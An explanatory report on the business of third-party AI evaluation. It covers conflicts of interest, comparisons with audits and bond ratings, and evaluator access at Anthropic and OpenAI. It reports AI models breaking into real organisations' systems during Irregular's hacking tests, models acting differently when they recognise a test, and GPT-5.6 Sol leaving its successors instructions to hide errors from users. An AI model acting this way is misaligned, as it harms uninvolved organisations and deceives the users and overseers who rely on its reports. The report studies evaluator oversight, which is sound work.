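Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv, tests models' hacking abilities in simulated computer networks that it hosts. It has about 35 employees and is one of the few specialists in this work, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026) reports that investors put $80 million into the company and valued it at $450 million in September 2025.

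Model developers pay Vals AI to test their models on work in fields such as law, finance and programming, and other businesses use the results to choose between models. Inc. Russia reports that Vals AI's revenue has grown eightfold since 2025 and that the company now has a separate programme for US federal agencies. Vals AI keeps its test questions private.

According to Cadena 3's *Vals, respaldada por Andreessen Horowitz, busca ser el estándar*, Vals AI co-founder Rayan Krishnan compares this business to students paying the College Board to take the SAT, a US university entrance exam. The comparison is imperfect because about two million students take the SAT each year, so losing one would barely affect the College Board's revenue. There are far fewer AI developers, and a testing firm with ten equal customers would lose a tenth of its revenue if one left. Vals AI also presents its tests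 as a way for developers to find weaknesses in their models. Developers who pay for this help could have an advantage when buyers compare models' scores.

Arena, formerly LMArena, sells evaluations alongside its public leaderboard. It started the service in September 2025 and reported that by December sales were running at about $30 million a year. In January 2026 investors valued the company at $1.7 billion. Developers who compete on the leaderboard can therefore also be Arena's customers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has invested in both Arena and Vals AI, and led a 2023 funding round for Mistral, a French AI developer. It could profit from both Mistral's success and the growth of companies that rank models.

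Companies can also pay to be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI work. Auditors first read a company's policies, then check records and interview staff to see whether the company follows them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. Schellman, an American audit firm, certified Anthropic. Unlike AI evaluators, firms that certify management systems can gain accreditation, and the US accreditation body ANAB has accredited Schellman. Under the international rules for such certifiers, Schellman can't advise a client on designing a management system that it audits.

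Consultancies and large accounting firms, such as PwC and Deloitte, sell AI assessments along with advice, software projects and other services. They have thousands of staff and existing relationships with businesses that use AI. Those relationships can give them a financial interest in the products they assess.

### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei called for outsiders to work inside AI companies. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Its staff will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards, and assess whether the models act as people intend. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they will be able to observe models during training, follow release decisions and speak to employees. Anthropic says it remains responsible for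 its models' safety.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for evaluation, so the figure isn't the price of an assessment. Some of Accenture's share may pay for a service it can sell to others, because the agreement isn't exclusive. Accenture plans to evaluate other AI developers, and Anthropic plans to bring in more evaluators, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

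Anthropic justified paying Accenture directly by saying the work was urgent, according to The Straits Times, although it would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term. Until then, it plans to try different arrangements with different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. METR, for example, would use its own money. Anthropic has a fair point that it couldn't create a pooled fund in a week, since it would need other contributors and someone else to run it. But its long-term preference comes with no deadline, and Accenture may have built a large business on direct payment before the funding changes.

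The two companies had already formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group in December 2025 to help other companies use Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on it, according to Anthropic (2025). Stanciuc notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. So Anthropic pays Accenture to look for faults in Claude, while Accenture earns money by helping clients adopt it. If Faculty found a serious fault, Accenture's sales staff might have to explain it to those clients.

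Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve its evaluations. Accenture's size may also protect it from pressure. Its revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be about 0.3% of the total. A firm with 35 employees might not survive losing such a client. But the managers responsible for Accenture's Anthropic account would still notice the loss, and they may influence the evaluators more than the company's total revenue does.

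Accenture also works with Anthropic's competitors. A week before the December deal, it announced a similar one with OpenAI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025). In September 2026 it set up a business group with Google Cloud and promised 1,000 engineers to help customers use Google's Gemini models, as Asianet Newsable's *Accenture Expands Federal AI Push With Google's Gemini Agents* reports. These deals make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but would create the same conflict of interest if Accenture evaluated OpenAI or Google. A harsh report on one company could also help Accenture sell another's products.

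It isn't clear how much Accenture will be free to publish. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic later told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from firms new to evaluating it, while they learn how its models operate. If Anthropic treats Faculty as one of these firms, it will both pay for the evaluation and have the right to approve the report.

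### What a client gets for the fee

Users of an open tool such as Inspect have to supply their own staff. If a model passes 90 of 100 tests, someone must still work out why it failed the other ten and whether those failures matter. A paid tester has time to do this and can write new tests when the first results are surprising.

The tester can also tailor its work to one system. A bank's AI assistant might answer general questions safely but issue refunds to the wrong customers because of a fault in its connection to the bank's records. Inspect's ready-made tests would probably miss that fault because the people who wrote them have never seen the bank's software. The bank could write its own test with Inspect, but it would need employees with the right skills.

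Some of this work must be done securely, because an unreleased model is commercially valuable and a detailed report on how to defeat its safeguards could help criminals. A client can pay for vetted staff and locked-down computers, set a delivery date, and require the tester to delete the data afterwards.

A contract also makes the tester accountable for its work. If the tester uses the wrong model or misses the deadline, the client can demand a repeat, withhold payment or sue. Inspect's users have no similar claim, because its MIT licence provides the software without a warranty. But the tester is usually accountable only to its client, so a hospital that bought a model because of a faulty assessment might have no easy way to recover its losses.

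### Price, privacy and duplicated work

A $120,000 assessment would use up 12% of a start-up's $1 million budget but would be a trivial expense for OpenAI. If hospitals or banks required paid assessments from their suppliers, small developers that couldn't afford one could lose business, even if their products were just as safe as larger developers' products. An evaluator could charge small developers less, but it would need larger clients or donors to make up the difference.

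The evaluator also has a commercial reason to keep its methods private, since competitors could copy them. Customers then have to rely on the evaluator's reputation, which is hard to judge when most of its reports are private too.

Unpublished reports can lead to duplicated work. If ten companies build products on the same model and each pays $120,000 to discover the same fault, they spend $1.2 million on information they could have got from one public report. The evaluator might recognise the fault after the first assessment but be unable to warn the other nine companies without breaching confidentiality. Private reports also make it harder to see whether evaluators favour paying clients, a bias researchers have found in other industries.

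### The break-ins during Irregular's tests

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests run by Irregular. The tests should have had no internet access. Anthropic's models compromised three organisations, and Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed all four companies' disclosures concerned the same issue. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attack on Hugging Face was a separate event.

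The companies gave different accounts of who was responsible. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between itself and a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). OpenAI and Meta attributed the problem to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular said it had made internet access available "unintentionally", as CyberScoop reports, and stressed that the models hadn't escaped from a sealed environment. That distinction helps explain the cause, but the organisations the models broke into had not agreed to take part in a test.

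A good contract for this kind of test would state who must confirm that the system is cut off from the internet, who watches for outside connections and who can stop the test. If Irregular's contracts assigned these duties, someone failed to carry them out properly. If they didn't, both sides went ahead without settling who was responsible for basic safety. Clients share the responsibility in either case, because they supplied models with strong hacking abilities and could have asked for proof that the environment was secure.

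The public learned about the incidents in stages. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and disclosed its incidents on 30 July. OpenAI followed on 4 August and Meta on 5 August, but Google didn't confirm its own until 18 September, seven weeks after Anthropic. In early August, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether any other clients were affected, saying that its investigation was continuing. It later said that it had told the affected developers in late July.

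Irregular later published findings from its investigation but did not say how many incidents there had been, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Public databases could not supply the number either. An August entry in the OECD's monitor, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta but not Google, whose involvement was not yet public. Client confidentiality might explain some of Irregular's silence, although that wasn't the reason it gave. Future contracts could require the tester to notify any outside victim immediately and to publish the number of incidents within a fixed period, even if the clients stay anonymous.

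The legal consequences are also unclear. Martin asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether the affected organisations were considering legal action or whether the police had contacted the companies, and none answered. A contract can settle which company pays for the damage, but it can't remove the victims' legal rights.

The incidents exposed weak quality control at a well-funded specialist with some of the richest clients in the industry. The same fault affected four developers because they all used the same supplier. Some experts thought that reports had exaggerated the danger, since the models were following instructions to hack what they took to be test systems. But StartupCafe notes that testers should have monitored outside traffic and stopped the tests immediately. The Next Web treats the case mainly as a failure of supplier management. That fits the evidence better than the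 idea that four companies separately lost control of their models.

Market pressure may not be enough to correct such failures. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would keep working with Irregular, and they have few other firms to choose from. No accreditation body had checked whether Irregular could contain the models it tested. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that Irregular promised to publish advice on running such tests safely. Free advice would at least let other evaluators learn from Irregular's mistake.

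Public funding doesn't prevent this kind of failure either. The UK's AI Security Institute let Anthropic's Mythos 5 access the internet during a test, and the model took action against real software developers. The institute also detected unusual data transfers from its research systems during a test of OpenAI's models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. Any evaluator that tests hacking abilities needs someone to check its containment, whoever funds it.

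### Open resources and paid assessments compared

Many evaluators combine open resources with paid assessment. For example, a paid tester can run its private questions on Inspect and publish the code but not the questions. The table compares a typical open resource with a typical paid assessment.

| | Open resources | Paid assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the user | No fee, but the user needs staff, computing power and often paid model access | A fee that small developers may be unable to afford |
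| Replicability | Others can repeat a test if they have its settings and the same version of the model | Outsiders usually can't repeat the work unless the evaluator publishes its methods |
| Resistance to gaming | Weak when developers can train on the questions | Stronger when questions stay private, but the client can influence the scope and wording |
| Depth | Usually the same tests for many systems | Tests fitted to one system, within the time and access the client allows |
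| Upkeep | Depends on grants, public money or volunteers, though anyone may take over the code | The seller can pay for it from fees while there are enough customers |
| Accountability | Anyone can find and report a fault, but nobody has to fix it | The evaluator answers to its client under the contract, but rarely to the public |

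## What happens to findings when the assessed company pays

A company that pays its own evaluator can end up with a flattering public record in three ways. It can try several evaluators until one passes its system. An evaluator can judge the system leniently in the hope of winning more work. Or the company can commission honest reports and publish only the favorable ones. A rule that stops one of these practices may not stop the others.

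### Shopping, leniency and selective publication

Suppose a system is unsafe and each evaluator independently has a probability p of wrongly passing it. The chance that n evaluators all correctly fail it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.2, a company has a 20% chance of getting a pass if it hires one evaluator and a 59% chance (1 − 0.8^4) if it can try four, even though none of the four favours it.

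The formula assumes that evaluators make mistakes independently. AI evaluators may not, because many use the same software and similar tests. If all four would miss the same faults, the company gains nothing by trying more than one, and the figure stays at 20%. If they share some methods, the figure would be between 20% and 59%.

A company that knows the evaluators' habits can go straight to the most lenient one. If three of four evaluators wrongly pass 5% of unsafe systems and the fourth passes 65%, the average is 20%, but a company that chooses the fourth has a 65% chance of getting an unsafe system passed on its first try. Trying several evaluators works only if the failures stay private, since readers would discount a pass that appeared beside three fails. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

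An evaluator that wants repeat work may choose gentler wording even if the client asks for nothing and nobody mentions the next contract. If it charges $120,000 a year and hopes to keep the client for five years, it has $480,000 of future income at stake when it writes its first report.

Selective publication can mislead readers even if every evaluator is honest. If a company commissions ten tests, does badly on three and publishes the other seven, readers see a perfect record. Developers who tested many private versions on Chatbot Arena could similarly choose which results to publish. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely lets outsiders tell whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

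Research from other industries mostly measures the combined effect of clients shopping around for assessors and assessors being lenient, because an assessor who expects clients to shop around has a reason to be lenient before any of them leave.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator at 473 industrial plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

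Since 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire and pay a private auditor. The auditor visited in three seasons each year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, the regulator already recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row.

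The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a new system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor that the plant had to accept. They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant (about $900) from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

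Audit reports were unreliable at the other plants, which kept the old system. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, and placed 73% in a narrow band just below it. When the colleges took their own measurements, 59% of readings were over the limit and only 19% fell in that band. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

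Some of these false readings probably came from auditors who skipped the work, rather than from auditors trying to favour the client. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Auditors also seem to have reported readings just under the limit for some plants that were far cleaner, which did not help those clients. AI companies that pay for too little testing time could get poor evaluations for the same reason, even from evaluators who don't want to please them.

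The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants in the new system than at plants that hired them directly, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. But auditors in the new system still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

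About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the plants' emissions. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the new system than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically spread around their average). Most of the difference was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raise the estimate, which drops to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped.

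The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. More honest reports changed what plants did mainly where a bad report was likely to have consequences. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator punished them most. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just above the limit.

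The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together and had too few plants to test them separately. The changes also depend on one another. Paying auditors from a central pool wouldn't stop plants from picking a lenient auditor if they could still choose. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old price, their fee wouldn't cover the cost of measuring. Without re-checks, auditors could keep the higher pay for themselves or pass some of it back to the plant.

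Some separate evidence supports paying auditors to be accurate. Reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, but this is a comparison between two years, and something else could have changed at the same time. The Gujarat results support the whole package and don't show that a pooled fund would work alone.

### Car inspections in New York

Drivers can easily shop for a lenient emissions test by taking a failed car to another garage. New York State fixes the price of the test, so garages can't compete by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 inspection stations from 2007 to 2010, when a test cost about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere.

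About 93% of cars passed. After controlling for each car's model, age, mileage and location, Bennett and colleagues found that each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since only about 7% of cars failed, one more competitor led a station to pass a little over 1% of the cars it would otherwise have failed.

Stations with many others nearby might pass more cars for innocent reasons, such as learning better repair methods from their neighbours. Bennett and colleagues checked this with 442 stations that inspect only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so can't lose customers. Their pass rates didn't rise with the number of stations nearby. Competition also had almost no effect on pass rates for cars from model year 2001 onwards, whose tests are harder to manipulate. It raised pass rates much more at new stations,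 which needed customers most, than at established ones.

Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year. When a customer left, the station lost more from repairs and servicing, which could bring in over $2,000 a year per car, than from the test fee. An AI evaluator that also sells other services, as Accenture does, can be similarly tempted to go easy on a client to keep its business.

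The New York study measures what happens when customers of ordinary stations have more choice. It doesn't compare different payers, because these customers always chose and paid for their own tests. The stations' locations weren't random, but the comparison with fleet stations makes other explanations less likely.

Cheating can leave a pattern in the results. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that the distribution of vehicle emissions results dropped abruptly at the legal limit, similar to the cluster of readings in Gujarat. When the state they studied tightened its limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Outsiders could look for a similar cluster of AI test scores just below the level at which a company considers a model dangerous, but they would need many more published results than they have now.

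### Bond ratings

Credit rating agencies grade the risk that a borrower won't repay its bonds. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974, when it began charging issuers too. For four years, both agencies rated the same bonds but only Moody's took money from the issuer.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this gap to study bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, its ratings were lower than Moody's ratings of the same bonds, but afterwards the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which by the researchers' estimate saved the issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. The increase appeared only for bonds where S&P had more reason to be generous, such as those likely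 to bring in higher fees. Because the study used Moody's ratings as a benchmark, a general improvement in the bond market can't explain the result.

Higher ratings could still have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that companies share more private information with an agency they have hired. It finds that the more optimistic ratings predicted higher future profits, and that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they started charging issuers. The two studies could both be right, since an agency paid by the issuer might get better information and also be more generous in interpreting it.

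Evidence on long relationships is harder to explain in this way. In *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, Mählmann (2011) found that companies that had been with a rating agency longer had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but didn't default less often. The benefit was larger for companies with more incentive to manipulate the information they supplied or pressure the agency. Some of these companies may have learned how to impress the agency, so the result doesn't prove that analysts were deliberately lenient. An AI developer that works with the same evaluator for years could also learn what the evaluator looks for.

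Charging someone other than the assessed company can create a different bias. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors wanted to buy these bonds, and a better rating let them do so while setting aside less capital. Businesses that had already bought an AI model might similarly prefer an evaluator who told them it was safe.

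Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to rate bundles of mortgages, and many bundles with the highest rating turned out to be much riskier than investors expected. Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an employee at one agency objected to a top rating, the bank would take its business to a more compliant agency. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang, who found that within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings of complex debt securities judged the securities more accurately than the more commercially minded team that issued the ratings.

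The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends charging issuers for ratings. It reports that securities with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years, even in the mortgage markets at the centre of the crisis. This shows that the agencies could rank risks, but they could still have understated all of them. If 10% of top-rated securities and 60% of the lowest-rated defaulted, the ranking would be right, but investors who expected only 1% of the top-rated ones to default would have been badly misled. AI evaluators could likewise rank five models correctly by risk but wrongly call the least risky one safe.

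### Reputation and liability

The main argument for letting companies pay is that evaluators have their own reasons to be honest. A favourable report is worth little if nobody believes it, so an evaluator known for leniency could lose business. Suppose an evaluator would gain $1 million by keeping a client happy but lose $10 million of other work if the public found out it had been lenient. Leniency would then lose money on average if the chance of exposure was above 10%.

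There is some evidence that reputation matters. After the Enron scandal, clients abandoned Enron's accounting firm, Arthur Andersen. Mählmann found that investors paid less for bonds from companies with long relationships with a rating agency, so they partly discounted the better ratings. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a separate paper on Gujarat, found that some auditors did good work even under the old system. The better auditors seemed to earn more, although the estimates are imprecise, and the regulator imposed fewer costly penalties on their clients.

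The last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because Duflo and colleagues suggest that good auditors used their reputations to shield selected clients from the regulator's scrutiny. An auditor can also attract work by becoming known for leniency, if clients care more about passing than about being believed.

Penalties have often been too weak or too rare to change this. Gujarat's regulator could already strike off dishonest auditors when 29% of readings were falsely reported as compliant. Bennett and colleagues cite studies from California, Mexico and New York which estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should have failed an older type of emissions test passed fraudulently. In 2010, New York revoked 66 inspection licences and suspended another 109, together about 1.5% of the stations in the study.

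Scholl cites the accountants for FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, who were fined just $745,000. He adds that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left. Lenders and shareholders also bear much of the cost of bad accounting, so the firm responsible may pay only a small part of it.

Scholl criticises a proposal to give AI developers partial protection from lawsuits if they pass a check by a licensed evaluator. A pass would then be worth more to the developer, and people harmed by the system would have less chance of holding the developer responsible. He argues by analogy with finance and offers no data on AI evaluators, but the incentive he describes is real.

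### How far the evidence applies to AI

Frontier AI evaluation differs from these markets in several ways that affect both the size of the bias and the chance of discovering it.

| | Pollution audits in Gujarat | Car tests in New York | Bond ratings | Frontier AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 473 plants in the experiment | Millions of drivers | Many bond issuers | A handful of leading developers |
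| Assessors | 42 audit firms in the first year | 11,423 stations | Two agencies in the study of the 1974 switch | A few dozen organisations |
| Way to find a wrong result | Measure the same chimney or outlet again | Look for patterns across many tests | See whether the borrower defaults | No agreed method |
| Typical wait | About ten days | Long enough to collect many results | Often years | Unknown |

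Companies have a harder time shopping for a pass when there are few evaluators. If only two can carry out a particular test, the company's chance of getting a wrong pass in the earlier example falls from 59% to 36%. But evaluators are more tempted to be lenient when they have few clients and can't easily replace them. More evaluators would make it easier to compare findings, but would also give companies more choice. In New York, stations' pass rates rose with the number of nearby competitors, up to about five or six.

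Duflo and colleagues suggest that assessors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, but note that even very concentrated markets in the United States have failed to produce reliable reports without a regulator. The small number of AI evaluators therefore doesn't guarantee honest evaluations.

Wrong results are much harder to prove in AI. In Gujarat, the colleges could return to the same chimney and use the same method as the auditor. Two honest AI evaluators can disagree because they tested a model under different conditions. A lenient evaluator could stop testing early and report that it found no dangerous ability. Kalkar and colleagues add that a finding should apply only to the model version and setting tested, so anyone re-checking it would need the same version under the same conditions.

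Exposure could also come too late to discourage leniency. If an unsafe model had a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year, there would be an 82% chance of no disaster in ten years (0.98^10). Until a disaster happened, the evaluator that wrongly approved the model would look as reliable as a careful one and could collect fees for approving many other models.

The bias could be smaller in AI for two reasons. A polluting plant in Gujarat needed a report to satisfy the regulator and had little use for an accurate one, but an AI developer may want to find faults before its customers do, and will often pay for a thorough search. Most AI developers also don't yet need to pass an outside evaluation to release a model, so they have less reason to look for a lenient evaluator. That could change as more laws require audits, as Illinois's law will from 2028.

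None of the AI studies described so far measures how much an evaluator's findings change when the assessed company pays. Such a study may exist, but the evidence of bias cited here comes from other industries. It gives good reason to expect some bias in paid AI evaluations, but we can't estimate the size of that bias from figures such as the 29% rate of false readings in Gujarat.

Researchers could measure the bias directly by planting known faults in test models. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. Researchers could randomly assign AI evaluators to be paid by the developer or by someone else, give both groups the same time and access, and count how many planted faults each group reports.

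The small size of the field would make such an experiment difficult. If 20 evaluators paid by the developer reported 14 of 20 faults, and 20 others reported 18, the gap would be large enough to worry anyone who relied on the reports. But it could plausibly be due to chance, and the experiment would have used 40 of the few dozen evaluators in the world.

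## Access controlled by the company under assessment

In the Gujarat experiment, plants had to admit whichever auditor the researchers assigned. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and decide how much each one may see, and they don't have to invite an evaluator back. This gives the companies some influence even over evaluators who take no money from them.

### What each level of access can show

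Anyone with an account can question a released model through the website or API that the company offers its customers. This is enough to find out whether an ordinary user can get dangerous help from the model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations that METR carried out without company involvement. They covered models from DeepSeek and from Alibaba's Qwen family, which anyone can download and run, so METR didn't have to stay on good terms with the developers. Downloading a model also lets evaluators study its internal workings, but it doesn't tell them how the developer trained it.

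An evaluator can help decide whether a company should release a model only by testing it beforehand. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4, and its *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that outside teams apply their own methods. The tests of GPT-5 included deception, hacking and planning laboratory experiments. If a developer trains a model for another month after outside tests, the model may gain an ability that no outside team has looked for.

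Data on unreleased models can also change an estimate of how fast AI is improving. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR, which had data on newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, put the figure at 1.9, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The difference is small compared with METR's margin of error of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz gives a better reason to value the extra data in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The internal models make it hard to believe that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue that it did.

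A model's internal workings include the activity inside its network and its raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before replying. Access to these can help an evaluator investigate whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. Earlier research by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models may act differently when they know someone is testing them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If a model noted in its chain of thought that a scenario looked artificial and then gave a harmless answer, an evaluator who saw only the answer would count it as good behaviour.

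Training records contain the tasks a developer set, the model's attempts at different stages and their scores. They can help an evaluator determine whether training taught a model to deceive. Suppose a model hid its mistakes in 1% of tasks early in training and in 6% by the end. If attempts that hid a mistake scored higher than attempts that admitted one, the scoring is a likely cause, and more training of the same kind would probably make the problem worse. An evaluator with only the finished model would see the 6% but not the reason for it. According to UA.News, OpenAI has published a real case in which GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for its successors to hide errors from users.

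Conversations with staff and access to their internal messages can show whether employees follow the company's written safeguards. A policy might require two people to approve a risky experiment, but an engineer could explain that one of them approves everything without looking. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

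Employees can also be wrong about their own company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort, and because individual employees feeling twelve times as productive doesn't mean the company is moving twelve times as fast.

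### The cost of losing access

A company may refuse further access to an evaluator that criticises it. If a harsh report raises the probability of losing future access by q, and the evaluator values that access at V, the evaluator's expected loss from the report is qV.

Suppose a nonprofit values a year's access to a company's unreleased models at $3 million, because donors would give that much for the work it makes possible. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing this access by 20 percentage points, the expected cost is 0.2 × $3 million, or $600,000. The paid evaluator in the earlier example had $480,000 of future fees at stake, so the same 20-point risk would cost it $96,000 in expectation. Nobody has measured these amounts at a real evaluator, but access can matter more than fees.

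Other developers may also react to the report. If it makes each of three more companies five percentage points less likely to grant access worth $3 million, the evaluator's expected loss rises by $450,000, to $1.05 million. This can put pressure on the evaluator even if none of the four companies has threatened anyone, as long as the evaluator believes they might become less willing to grant access.

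Even an evaluator that cares only about public safety might accept softer wording this year to keep its access, so that it can warn the public about a more dangerous model next year. A rule against taking the company's money doesn't remove this motive, and the people who act on it may feel they are being responsible.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in the California State Assembly who has worked on the state's laws on AI evaluators, says evaluators have told her they worry about losing access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she gives their reasoning as "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". She asks what they avoid saying to keep their access and contracts. Her account is second-hand and doesn't name the evaluators, but METR and Redwood Research admitted that a similar worry affected their report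 on the Hugging Face attack.

The risk of losing access may be smaller than evaluators fear. A company that dropped an evaluator after a critical report would attract suspicion. OpenAI agreed to new work with METR less than three months after METR's report came out. But outsiders can't tell whether a gentler report would have won METR better terms.

Companies can also use access as a reward. Anthropic told Reuters that it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication rights after SecureBio's review of one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. At its current tier, SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish that review, which will also help determine whether it moves up a tier. If moving up were worth $1 million to an evaluator and a harsh review made it 30 percentage points less likely, the review would cost the evaluator an expected $300,000, even with no risk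 of losing existing access.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI decided how much time the team investigating the Hugging Face attack had. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher initially got two days on site, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. METR's donors paid for its share of the work.

Three people who each read 500 messages or logs a day would get through 9,000 in six days, which isn't much when many AI agents have been exchanging messages at machine speed. The investigators wrote that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than that of human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

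OpenAI deserves some credit for extending the visit. But a team that expects two days rather than six may spend the first afternoon on whatever looks easiest to confirm, and leave no time for a search that could turn up nothing. With more time, the investigators could also have checked a larger sample of the agents' work by hand.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have since promised longer visits. Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access on 15 October 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this information and share their evidence and conclusions with the public.

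The terms followed a dispute over who would control publication. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic became more open in the negotiations, according to a person familiar with them. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access.

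OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes general protocols on employee discussions, conflicts of interest and publication, which presumably apply to all four. The table below covers terms specific to a particular evaluator, with "unspecified" where no term is given.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
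|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months | Unspecified | Six weeks from early December | Unspecified |
| Systems seen | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk assessment teams see them | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Checkpoints, training and test records and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A handful of models, their chains of thought and selected alignment evaluations | Model internals during training |
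| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI approves, though Apollo can suggest others | Unspecified | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Unspecified |
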